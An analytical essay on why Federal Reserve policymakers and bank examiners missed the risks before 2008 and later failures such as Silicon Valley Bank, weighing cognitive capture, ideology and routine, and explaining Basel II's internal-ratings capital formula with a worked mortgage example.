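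Bies's question exposed a weakness in supervising banks one at a time. A bank that sells a bad loan becomes safer, but the loan is as bad as before and someone still owns it. A lender would also have used the phrase about a market need to describe the business. Bies was far from complacent, though, and said that supervisors had not done "a sterling job". Mark Olson, a fellow governor, wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be the last to recognise the risk they held. Both had been bankers before they joined the Board, which counts against any theory that it must be former bankers who play down the dangers.

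The discussion nevertheless ended in reassurance. Michael Moskow of Chicago found the staff's information "comforting", and Cathy Minehan of Boston agreed, although she also worried about untested credit derivatives. At the end of the second day even Bies said she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and capital. But the boom had contributed to those profits, and the capital offered as much protection as it appeared to only if mortgages were still as safe as the capital rules assumed.

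Bies asked about the market for mortgage securities again in September 2005. When she finished, Greenspan asked whether the committee should break for coffee, and her questions seem to have gone unanswered. In December 2006, when Ben Bernanke was chairman, she told colleagues that many recently securitised mortgages were much riskier than investors had realised. Most members saw a two-track economy, with housing and car-making weak and everything else healthy. Bernanke estimated that the weak part made up about 15 percent of the economy. That was a reasonable way to estimate lost output, but it gave little indication of how mortgage losses would spread through banks that had borrowed heavily to hold the mortgages.

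### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Seven years before the housing discussion, the committee had seen how such losses could spread. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel Prize-winning finance theorists and a former Fed governor. It borrowed money to bet that small gaps between the prices of related assets would close, as they had in the recent past. Each bet earned little, so the fund made enormous ones. When Russia's debt crisis unsettled markets in 1998, the gaps widened and the fund nearly failed. The Fed feared that the fund's creditors might fail too, so it brokered a rescue by a group of banks.

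The FOMC discussed the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management on September 29, 1998. William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, reported that more than fifteen institutions had "very large" positions with the fund. Peter Fisher, who managed the Fed's market operations, said the fund had $1.45 trillion of off-balance-sheet positions. He put the leverage on these at 100 or 200 to 1, but admitted he did not know how to calculate it. Greenspan could understand one bank failing to notice, but found the list of institutions that had missed it "mind boggling". Laurence Meyer, a governor, complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did, and urged the Fed to study the episode.

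After one further conference call, the committee almost stopped discussing LTCM. Golub and colleagues found only two passing mentions in its meetings from 1999 to 2006. LTCM came up in 12 of the 14,253 documents that the Fed published between 1998 and 2008.

It matters that the committee forgot LTCM's near-collapse, because the Fed relied on lenders to police their borrowers. LTCM's lenders had failed to do so, even though they had their own money at stake and some of the best analysts in the world. Officials who did remember the 1998 rescue may have seen it as a success, since the fund wound down its positions in a fairly orderly way, and concluded that the Fed was good at containing trouble once it arrived.

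### Rajan's warning and Greenspan's admission

In August 2005, two months after the housing discussion, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference that gave reason to doubt that lenders would protect themselves. He argued that pay schemes and financial innovation rewarded managers for short-term profits and for copying one another, at the risk of catastrophe. A manager who collects a bonus each year may sensibly take a risk that will ruin the firm once in twenty years. The conference was largely a tribute to Greenspan, who was about to retire. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise slightly Luddite and largely misguided. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended Greenspan's approach.

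In May 2005 Greenspan warned that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could bring losses to the firms that traded with it, and that firms' own stress tests might underestimate this danger. But he believed that the firms' self-interest was the best safeguard available. In 1999 he and other senior officials recommended exempting privately negotiated derivatives from federal regulation, and Congress did so the following year.

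In October 2008, former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told a House committee that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their own shareholders. He also said that loan officers had known far more about the risks and the borrowers than even the Fed's best regulators. This was probably true of individual loans, and it explains why a regulator would defer to lenders. But lenders did not necessarily act on what they knew, particularly when they were about to sell the loans.

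### Paradigm, models and routine

Golub and colleagues test four explanations for the committee's lack of concern: capture, Greenspan's ideology, academic models and the Fed's own routines. They find no evidence of capture, by which they mainly mean corruption or officials' hopes of well-paid jobs in the industry, but they point out that nobody would expect public documents to show traces of these. They also accept that shared theories and standards of evidence might bias a regulator without its noticing, and that this is very hard to prove. In their conclusion they call such cognitive capture "much more plausible" than corruption. The study is therefore good evidence against corruption and job-seeking, but it doesn't settle whether cognitive capture occurred.

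Golub and colleagues think ideology mattered, though in a milder form than Greenspan's critics suggest. Officials argued at length over whether there was a housing bubble, but they shared three working assumptions: monetary policy should aim at inflation, firms' self-interest generally restrained risk better than rules did, and the Fed could limit the damage after a bubble burst. The paper's published abstract calls the last of these "post hoc interventionism". Bernanke had defended a version of it in academic papers with the economist Mark Gertler, and Greenspan tentatively concluded in 2004 that it had worked after the stock market bubble burst. Officials who were confident in this approach had little reason to act even if they suspected a housing bubble.

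Academic models influenced the committee indirectly, through the forecasts that Fed staff prepared before each meeting in a document called the Greenbook. The staff made these forecasts with a model called FRB/US, in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. A simulated crash therefore reduced spending but did not bring down banks. More than 60 percent of the committee's references to the Greenbook from 2005 to 2007 were supportive. In the first part of the January 2006 edition, 3 of the 51 pages covered finance. In September 2007 David Stockton, the Fed's research director, admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

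The committee's routine made it harder for a worried member to change the discussion. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, which left little room for one person's doubt to develop into a shared argument. They also worked hard to reach consensus and settle the exact wording of the public statement.

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, put more of the blame on economics itself. They argue that the committee relied mainly on macroeconomic theory to understand events, and that this made the links between foreclosures, mortgage securities and the wider economy hard to see. Members also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively. The June 2005 meeting fits this description well.

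Their earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, applied topic modelling to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, which shows what subjects people discussed and whether they connected them. Macroeconomics dominated throughout, and the committee discussed housing, subprime lending and the securities as separate subjects. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on September 15, 2008, the committee showed surprisingly little awareness that an economic meltdown was under way.

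The two studies seem to disagree about theory. Golub and colleagues describe a pragmatic committee that seldom cited academic work. They found that nobody mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all available information, at any meeting from 1996 to 2007. But people rarely name the ideas they take for granted, and an official who asks only how a fall in house prices would affect consumer spending is using a macroeconomic frame whether or not she mentions a theory. The harder problem for both studies is that a committee that sets interest rates would talk mostly about macroeconomics anyway, so the frame may have come as much from the job as from the members' education.

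### Buiter's charge and Blinder's reply

Neither study finds that Wall Street told the committee what to think. Willem Buiter made roughly that accusation in *Central banks and financial crises* (2008), the paper in which he introduced his term for cognitive capture. He wrote that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". He was writing about the Fed's conduct after credit markets froze in August 2007, and he thought banks had exaggerated how much their troubles would hurt everyone else.

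Part of his evidence was how quickly the Fed cut interest rates, by a total of 3.25 percentage points. On January 21 and 22, 2008, it cut rates by 0.75 points between scheduled meetings, when the only news he could find was a fall in share prices and fear in the financial sector. He suspected that some of the selling in Europe came from Société Générale, a French bank that was selling off a rogue trader's positions. He saw the same pattern in the cuts that followed LTCM's troubles in 1998, which had led people to speak of a "Greenspan put". A put lets an investor sell at a guaranteed price, and the phrase implied that the Fed gave investors similar protection for free.

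Buiter admitted that this is hard to prove, because falling share prices can themselves weaken the economy or signal that it is about to weaken. Later events also weakened his case. He had criticized the Fed for, among other things, overestimating the harm to the economy from financial firms shrinking their balance sheets. The revised version of his paper is dated September 14, 2008. Lehman failed the next day, and the recession became the worst since the 1930s. The bankers may have been arguing in their own interest in January, but their view was closer to the truth than his.

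Buiter's point about collateral has held up better. In March 2008 the Fed began lending on new terms to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade directly with it. One programme offered them up to $200 billion of Treasury securities in exchange for riskier assets, including mortgage securities, and another offered overnight cash. Many of the riskier assets had no reliable market price. The Fed left their valuation to the dealer's clearing bank, which acted as the dealer's agent and could use its own internal model. The Fed then applied its usual discount to the bank's figure. Buiter thought this gave the dealer and its bank an incentive to overstate the assets' value. The European Central Bank valued such assets itself, although it kept its methods secret.

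Here the Fed relied on the industry's own numbers, and its losses depended on their accuracy. That does not show why it did so, because habit and haste could explain it. Clearing banks apparently already valued collateral in the Fed's ordinary dealings with these firms, and the Fed was setting up emergency programmes within days of one another while the investment bank Bear Stearns was collapsing. Buiter was also arguing from incentives, not from evidence that anyone had cheated.

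Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, gave the formal reply to Buiter's paper at Jackson Hole. He thought the Fed's performance had been flawed but "pretty good under the circumstances". He told a story about a Dutch boy who finds a leak in a dike, decides that plugging it would only encourage careless builders, and walks home while the town floods. *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Macroblog, called his defence forthright and witty. Buiter countered in a note to the revised paper that Blinder had shown one could be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance".

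The story is a reply to people who would have let the banks fail. Buiter was not quite one of them, since he agreed that the Fed had done many things right in the immediate crisis. He objected to its generous terms and to how little it demanded from shareholders and managers in return. Few participants appeared to support him, according to a Wall Street Journal blog quoted in Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). But central bankers made up much of the audience, so their disapproval is weak evidence of who was right.

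Buiter accuses the Fed of paying too much attention to financial firms from August 2007, but the transcripts show that the committee paid them too little before 2007. A Fed that trusted banks in good times and sympathised with them in bad times might do both. But if both inattention and excessive attention count as signs of capture, it is hard to say what evidence could count against it. The regional reports prepared for four meetings in 2005 and 2006 also fit the charge of capture poorly. They cite contacts in ordinary business about seven times as often as contacts in finance, though the Fed compiles these reports to describe local business conditions, and they would not record a governor's conversations with bankers.

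### Economics as a common source

Officials and bankers may have agreed because both had learned the same economics. By the late 2000s almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials had doctorates in economics, and some of its researchers earned more for publishing in prestigious journals. If bankers learned similar ideas at similar universities, their agreement with officials would not show that one group had influenced the other. It also would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry. Kwak's account is more flexible, because he thinks academic prestige can lead regulators to respect ideas that suit the industry. But it risks treating any mistaken theory as capture if banks happened to profit from it.

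The answer also depends on the assumption. The priority given to inflation came from central banking and academic research, and there is little reason to trace it to Wall Street. Confidence that the Fed could clean up after a bubble burst had a similar origin, although banks gained from it. The belief that lenders would restrain themselves is the best candidate for cognitive capture, since the industry believed this about itself and officials kept believing it despite what they had seen in 1998. But Greenspan's free-market convictions could also explain it, and the transcripts don't show where officials learned the views they expressed.

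Academic finance also had some ties to the industry, as the theorists who founded LTCM show. Wall Street's money and prestige may have helped shape the economics that officials later learned, and so influenced the Fed indirectly. Testing this would require evidence about universities, which transcripts of Fed meetings do not contain. People trained in economics could still see the danger. Rajan was an academic economist, and Gallin's method of comparing prices with rents was standard in economics.

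If regular contact with bankers changed how officials thought, the effect should have been strongest among the Fed's bank supervisors, but they had few chances to pass that thinking on to the committee. From 1996 to 2007, senior staff of the supervision division took part in only four of the committee's meetings, including those on LTCM and on housing, and members mentioned the division eight times. The warning about Florida at the housing meeting had come from Guynn's bank supervisors in Atlanta.

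## New York Fed examiners inside the largest banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept a permanent team of examiners at each of the biggest institutions in its district, and these examiners dealt with bankers almost every day. There are good records of their work because other parts of the Fed reviewed it and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later published many of the documents.

### How the resident teams worked

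The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2005), written by reviewers from other regional Reserve Banks, describes how the New York Fed supervised large banks. A relationship team, led by a "central point of contact", monitored a single firm continuously. Its members worked on site, read the firm's internal reports and regularly met its managers. Specialists in credit, markets and other risks moved between firms and could compare them, but relied on the relationship team for access to managers and information. Each year the New York Fed sent the firm a letter summarizing its findings and rated it on a five-point scale, on which 2 meant satisfactory. The OCC, which supervised national banks, had its own resident team of about 50 examiners at Citibank, according to OCC testimony (2010).

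Most of what an examination team knew came from the bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Citibank European Structured Credit Derivatives Target Exam* (2005) describes how the bank limited its traders' bets on corporate and other debt. Citibank's risk managers checked the limits daily, using figures mainly from a risk group inside the trading business and a reporting group in New York. An examiner who read these reports could ask whether the traders had kept within their limits, but the bank had set the limits and designed the measurements.

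Examiners probably had to work inside the banks, because a trading bank's positions change every day and outsiders cannot reconstruct them from quarterly accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Operations Review Report* (2009), though critical, described the New York examiners as "highly effective" at gathering information from many firms quickly when trouble broke out.

Examiners can also use a bank's data without accepting its conclusions. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, New York Fed staff moved into the four remaining large investment banks. In June the Fed tested whether each would have enough cash if lenders pulled back, and Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch failed. *March to August 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, recounts that Lehman passed its own tests with billions of dollars to spare. The Fed's staff had chosen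 harsher assumptions. Doing so was easier after Bear Stearns than it would have been in 2006, and by then the Fed was also lending to these firms and could lose money if they collapsed.

The New York Fed's relationship staff and specialists had to discuss each finding in a "vetting" session before it reached a bank. They went over the reasons for the examination, the main issues and what to tell the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2005 reviewers thought this produced well-argued documents. But nobody kept a record of the sessions, so if colleagues talked an examiner out of a concern, it could go unrecorded.

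Bank executives might also hear findings before receiving them in writing. According to an internal Federal Reserve email, *Question on Citi COIC matter* (2008), examiners briefed Citigroup's senior risk officer, David Bushnell, and its general counsel on April 3, 2007, six days before the New York Fed delivered its written findings. Such a briefing lets a bank correct factual errors in the findings, but also dispute them. The email does not show that Citigroup won any concession. The examiners used the meeting partly to warn that they might refer one violation to the Justice Department.

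### What the examiners knew about Citigroup

Citigroup's examiners were busy with its most recent scandal, which involved complex transactions the bank had structured for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In July 2003, Citigroup signed a written agreement with the New York Fed to improve its controls. Hill (2005), writing to the bank for the New York Fed, described a review of how Citigroup handled deals that carried "heightened legal or reputational risks". Such a review covers whether a deal could embarrass the bank or put it in court, but not necessarily how much the bank would lose if house prices fell.

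The Federal Reserve's 2005 reviewers found that compliance, governance and requests for information took up much of the Citigroup team's energy, and that the team was too small to watch the firm consistently. They also found that average tenure on more than one New York team was less than 15 months. This complicates Kwak's argument that officials find it hard to act against people they see repeatedly, because many of these examiners had little time to form lasting ties with bankers. High turnover makes cultural capture less likely, but it also makes examiners more dependent on the bank's information, because newcomers to a huge trading bank rely heavily on its explanations.

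Meanwhile Citigroup was expanding its business in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools securities, in this case mostly risky slices of subprime mortgage securities, and divides the pool into new slices. The rating agencies gave the top, or "super-senior", slices their highest grade. Citigroup created $18.5 billion of CDOs in 2005 and $36.6 billion in 2006. It could not easily sell the super-senior slices because they paid investors so little.

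From 2003 to 2006 Citigroup moved $25 billion of these slices to separate legal entities, which paid for them by issuing short-term debt. Citibank promised to buy the debt if investors stopped doing so, a guarantee known as a liquidity put. This meant that the securities were off the balance sheet, but the bank would get them back if nobody else wanted them. Citigroup also sponsored seven structured investment vehicles, which borrowed to buy mortgage securities and other assets. It had no contractual duty to rescue them, but in December 2007 it took them onto its balance sheet to protect its reputation. The New York Fed criticised Citigroup only afterwards for not having considered this risk earlier.

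In late 2005, examiners recorded some warnings in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Citibank London Correlation Book* (2005). They noted weak technology, a history of manual processing, and CDO positions that had been placed in Citibank itself since that spring. The bank's risk managers did not track the risk of each legal entity separately. The examiners recommended a follow-up once business returned to normal.

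The OCC knew more than the New York Fed. Its staff looked at the liquidity puts and super-senior slices while checking Citibank's compliance with the enforcement action that followed Enron, but they did not examine how much the bank could lose on them. They also found some weaknesses in the bank's risk management and accepted executives' promises to work on them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found no sign in the New York Fed's documents that its examiners independently knew of Citigroup's two main problems, poor control of risk across the whole firm and poor control of how it created CDOs. That seems slightly too harsh, since the London notes touch on both problems. But the notes dealt with one trading desk, and nobody seems to have applied the lesson to the whole firm.

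The New York Fed's annual report on Citigroup, delivered on April 9, 2007, raised the bank's rating and described its risks as managed "in a satisfactory manner". That year a Citigroup risk presentation, which members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited at a hearing, put the investment bank's subprime exposure at $13 billion. This was less than a quarter of the total, because the presentation listed another $16 billion of super-senior slices and $27 billion of puts separately. Charles Prince, then chief executive, recalled Bushnell saying that house prices would have to fall 30 percent nationwide before the CDOs caused trouble. Some analysts had calculated in 2006 that a fall of 4 percent could begin to hurt the top slices of CDOs like these.

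In November 2007 Citigroup announced billions of dollars of losses. In a memo that month, supervisors wrote that managers had believed the credit risk in the super-senior slices was "negligible". The New York Fed and the OCC waited until April 2008 to downgrade the firm to less than satisfactory. In November 2008 the government rescued it with $20 billion of capital and guarantees on some of its assets, as described in SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the inspector general for the bank bailout.

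The Fed's reviewers returned to New York at the end of 2009 and called the supervision of Citigroup "less than effective". They thought the team was well qualified but slow to change ratings and undisciplined in checking whether the bank had fixed its problems. In their wider review, they found similar habits among New York examiners, who tended to update ratings once a year, even when a firm was visibly deteriorating. Some examiners closed problems based on a reply from the bank's managers, with no record of testing the fix. At one unnamed firm, the team had not reviewed the central risk department for years.

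The later reviewers attributed most of the shortcomings to the crisis, which had forced the New York Fed to move staff to emergency work. That is a fair excuse for 2008 and 2009, but not for April 2007, and reviewers in 2005 had already complained about late risk assessments and missing records. Yet the 2005 reviewers had also called New York's model a best practice and praised the Citigroup team for following up problems. These reviewers came from the Chicago, Cleveland and Richmond Feds and did not work inside Citigroup, but they also missed the danger and mostly approved of New York's system.

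### Did they lack the power to act?

Officials at both agencies blamed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banking, securities and insurance businesses combine under one parent. The act required the Fed to rely as far as possible on the agencies that supervised each subsidiary, and it made it harder, though not impossible, for an agency to examine businesses outside its jurisdiction. The Fed, the OCC, the SEC, the OTS, state agencies and foreign regulators each supervised parts of Citigroup. Citibank held 49.5 percent of the group's assets in 2006, according to the OCC, so an examiner there saw about half the firm.

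This better explains why nobody added up the whole exposure than why regulators neglected its parts. Citibank itself had made the promises known as liquidity puts, so the OCC clearly had authority over them. The Fed was responsible for the parent company and rated its risk management. The commission's majority concluded that regulators generally had the power they needed but chose not to use it, and cited the New York Fed's failure to restrain Citigroup as an example, according to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*. Four of the ten commissioners did not sign the report.

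The New York Fed was short of staff, but it could have done more about it. Greenspan said that Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed from 2003 to 2009, never called him to ask for more resources after the 2005 review, according to ProPublica's *The Call Geithner Didn’t Make*. However, managers in New York were already adding people to the Citigroup team when the reviewers visited. Geithner answered "Absolutely" when asked at a Senate hearing whether his supervision should have been more effective, according to ProPublica's *Geithner Book*.

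The Citigroup examiners mostly seem not to have recognised how large the danger was, which suggests cognitive capture or plain error more than fear. Little in the record indicates that they saw the danger and their superiors silenced them. Citigroup's chief executive said that he had not known about the $43 billion of puts and super-senior slices until September 2007 either. An examiner who relied on senior managers for her understanding of the firm could hardly have known more than they did.

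### What David Beim found in 2009

Fear was a larger theme in a study the New York Fed commissioned of itself. William Dudley, Geithner's successor as president, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why the New York Fed had failed to foresee the crisis and gave him unlimited access, according to *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation republished by PropertyCasualty360. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen New York Fed officials. Their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) was confidential until the crisis commission released it.

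The interviewees described deference to both the banks and the markets. Supervisors on the relationship teams needed information and cooperation from the banks, and some became reluctant to press too hard for either. One interviewee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Officials also recalled a general belief that markets corrected themselves, which made supervisors hesitate to impose their own views on a bank. Greenspan had long held this belief, so the examiners could have absorbed it from their own institution as easily as from the banks.

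Staff also deferred to their superiors. They said they preferred to know what the boss thought before giving an opinion, and that people whose ideas had failed a few times stopped offering them. Decisions needed consensus, and seeking it tended to whittle down findings and soften the language that reached the bank. The 2005 reviewers had noticed something similar when New York's managers admitted to a tradition of sharing information only with those who needed it.

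In Beim's explanation, supervision can weaken even if no one admires bankers. Suppose a New York Fed examiner at Citigroup has a serious but unproven worry about a profitable trading desk. Her colleagues want stronger evidence, the relationship team wants to preserve its access to the bank, and her manager wants a finding that everyone can sign. Each request is reasonable, but all of them benefit the bank. By the time they agree, her worry may have become a suggestion that the bank improve its documentation. An outsider reading the final letter could not tell whether she had deferred to the bank or to her colleagues.

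Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire independent thinkers, even if some proved disruptive, and that senior managers encourage staff to question and disagree. His evidence is limited. He interviewed a small number of people soon after the crisis, when blaming the culture was easier than admitting a personal mistake, and he had no comparable interviews from an agency that had done well. But the officials were describing their own workplace to a man their president had hired, and they had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

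### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming her superiors had punished her for refusing to change a negative finding, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether this was true, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*.

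Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work, which journalists made public in September 2014 (ProPublica, *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*). In early 2012, her colleagues discussed a deal in which Goldman temporarily took ownership of some shares in the Brazilian subsidiary of Santander, a Spanish bank. Goldman earned a fee, and the deal made it easier for Santander to meet a European capital requirement. One official called the deal "legal but shady", which WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency* also reported.

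After the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, one of them worried that the firm might take their curiosity as criticism and stop telling them about such transactions. The Fed can legally demand a bank's records, but an examiner cannot demand a document she does not know exists, so it was reasonable to worry about what Goldman would volunteer. But if examiners avoid criticising a bank to keep it talking, they give up much of the reason for wanting the information.

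Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors thought it had a policy, though perhaps a poor one, and pressed her to change her conclusion. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns about any institution. On one recording, a supervisor told her that the problem was less her knowledge than how colleagues perceived her. Her critics can take this as proof that she was hard to work with, but it is also close to Beim's earlier warning that useful examiners might be disruptive.

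The recordings are rare direct evidence of examiners weighing a bank's goodwill as they decided how hard to push. Official reviews can only reconstruct such decisions afterwards. However, the recordings cover only one team, and Segarra chose when to record. They do not prove why she lost her job or that Goldman escaped a penalty it deserved.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023. The San Francisco Fed supervised it, so the case can show whether supervisors outside New York had similar habits after the post-2008 reforms. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it disclosed losses, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

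Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's unusually critical review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure on April 28, 2023. The bank's assets had tripled from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable this made it. They rated it well managed until the summer of 2022, but when it failed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff began preparing a stronger enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not delivered it seven months later.

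Silicon Valley Bank's case resembles Citigroup's in one respect. In April 2022, when Silicon Valley Bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank held the same bonds. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding on the bank's interest rate modelling until November.

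The failure in San Francisco was mostly different from the one at Citigroup, because the examiners saw many of the problems but acted slowly. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this, but they had learned it from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior. The pressure dated from the years after 2017, when President Trump's appointees led the Fed's supervision and Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size. Politics therefore explains more of this failure than time spent with bankers does, although banks had lobbied for the looser rules.

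Barr was judging a period when his predecessor was in charge, and Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that he had prepared the review without involving the rest of the Board. The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until the day the bank failed. This looked terrible, but directors of the regional Fed banks have no part in supervision, and nothing in the review suggests that he influenced the examiners.

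### The change of direction since 2025

Bowman took charge of supervision in June 2025. That autumn the Fed announced it would cut the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank deficient in one of three areas could still count as well managed.

The operating principles the Fed published in November 2025 affect examiners more directly. They tell staff to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The record gives Bowman some support. Examiners at Citigroup concentrated on compliance while the mortgage risk grew, and most of the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank did not address the risk that caused it to fail. Barr, still a governor, warned that the changes would make examiners slower to act. Examiners who must first show that a risk is material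 face the higher burden of proof that staff in San Francisco had described, and that burden is hard to meet because the largest risks often look harmless while they are still making money.

The principles also tell examiners to accept internal auditors' confirmation that a bank has fixed a problem, provided that the Fed rates the audit department as satisfactory. This avoids duplicate work, and internal auditors know the bank better than examiners do. It also revives a practice that the Federal Reserve's reviewers criticised in 2009, with the required rating added as a safeguard. That safeguard works only if the rating is sound, and in one case the reviewers described, New York examiners had rated a firm's internal audit satisfactory without asking why it had missed the outsized risks in some of the firm's businesses.

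## Basel II: capital rules that used banks' own risk estimates

Examiners at Citigroup learned most of what they knew from the bank's own reports. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in June 2004, also made regulators rely on information from banks. It let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates largely determined how much capital the banks needed.

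### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

Central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centres founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. Its agreements take effect only when countries write them into their own rules. The first, Basel I (1988), required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. It sorted assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights. Government bonds had a weight of zero, so banks needed no capital against them. Corporate loans had a weight of 100 percent and mortgages 50 percent, regardless of the borrower.

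Banks learned to exploit these categories. A loan to a blue-chip company required the same capital as a retail customer's overdraft, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskier loan (Lall 2012, *From failure to failure*). It could also use securitisation to move loans off its balance sheet. Capital levels rose after Basel I took effect but had begun to fall by the late 1990s. Regulators therefore had a good public-interest reason to want rules that followed risk more closely. Large banks also wanted such rules, because they expected them to lower their capital requirements.

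The Committee announced a review in September 1998. It wanted the new agreement to cover more kinds of risk and put banks on a more equal footing, without lowering the overall level of capital in the system.

Under Basel II, smaller banks would use a refined version of the old weights, based partly on rating agencies' grades. A bank with its supervisor's approval could instead use the internal ratings-based approach. In the advanced version, the bank estimated how likely each type of borrower was to default, how much it would lose if that happened and how much the borrower would owe at the time. The Committee supplied the formula that turned these estimates into a capital requirement. It had gone further in the mid-1990s for the securities and derivatives that banks traded, accepting the banks' own value-at-risk models.

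### The mortgage formula

For a home mortgage whose borrower has not defaulted, the formula is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

| Symbol | Meaning | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| K | Capital requirement, as a share of the amount owed | Result of the formula |
| PD | Probability of default: the average share of such borrowers who default in a year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults, allowing for a downturn | The bank |
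| R | Correlation: how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the general economy; 0.15 for mortgages | The Committee |
| 0.999 | Confidence level: capital should be enough in 999 years out of 1,000 | The Committee |
| N | The standard normal distribution function, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability | Mathematics |
| G | The inverse of N, which turns a probability into a position on the bell curve | Mathematics |

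In the formula, a borrower defaults when his assets are worth less than he owes. Their value depends partly on the borrower's own luck and partly on the economy. G(PD) marks how far the value must fall for a default. The rest of the expression inside N represents an economy so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years, and N gives the share of borrowers who would default in such a year. Multiplying by LGD converts that share into losses. The formula subtracts PD because banks should cover ordinary losses from income and reserves, and need capital only for the rest.

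Suppose a bank assumes that 1 percent of its mortgage borrowers default in an average year and that it loses 20 percent of the loan on each default. G(0.01) is −2.326, and √0.15 × G(0.999) is 1.197. Their sum is about −1.130, and dividing it by √0.85 gives −1.225. N(−1.225) is 0.110, so 11 percent of borrowers default in the very bad year. Subtracting the ordinary 1 percent leaves 10 percent, and multiplying that by the 20 percent loss gives a capital requirement of 2 percent. The table compares this result with that of a bank that assumes half as many defaults. Both calculations omit the small scaling factor that the Committee added to the final requirement.

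| | Basel I | Basel II, 1% default rate | Basel II, 0.5% default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the very bad year | Not estimated | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Capital requirement | 4% | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| Capital for $1 billion of mortgages | $40 million | $20 million | $12.5 million |

The mortgages could be identical in all three columns. Changing the assumed default rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the capital the bank must hold by $7.5 million. Halving the assumed loss halves the requirement.

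The Committee chose a standard of one year in a thousand partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. But the standard offers much less protection if those estimates come from years in which house prices only rose. Both inputs would then be too low, and the formula would produce a precise figure for a milder disaster than the one that could happen.

### The trial of 2004

In October 2004 the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS asked large American banking groups to calculate their capital requirements under the new approach, and 26 took part in this fourth quantitative impact study, or QIS-4. The agencies' *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that the total minimum requirement was 15.5 percent lower than under Basel I. Half of the groups had reductions of more than 26 percent. Requirements fell by 61 percent for ordinary mortgages and by 74 percent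 for home equity credit lines, but rose by 66 percent for credit cards.

The banks' mortgage estimates were close to those in the example. On average, weighted by portfolio size, they assumed a default rate of about 1.4 percent and a loss of about 18 percent on loans that defaulted. The median bank assumed 0.5 percent and 16 percent.

The banks also disagreed widely about the risk of the same loans. In his Senate testimony as FDIC chairman, *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, Powell (2005) reported that banks had assigned risk weights from 5 to 80 percent to identical mortgages. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, $1 billion of loans would require $4 million of capital at the lowest weight and $64 million at the highest. The agencies concluded that differences in data and methods mattered more than differences in loan quality.

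The trial had limits. The banks worked from unfinished rules, supervisors did not check their figures, and the economy was doing well, which lowers requirements under this approach. Only a handful of banks had adjusted any of their loss estimates for a downturn, and many had less than the required five to seven years of data. These flaws made the requirements too low, but some banks also chose cautious figures where they lacked data, and most could not yet count all their guarantees and collateral, which made the requirements too high. The agencies could not tell which effect was larger. Even so, the results were far from the Committee's goal of maintaining the overall level of capital.

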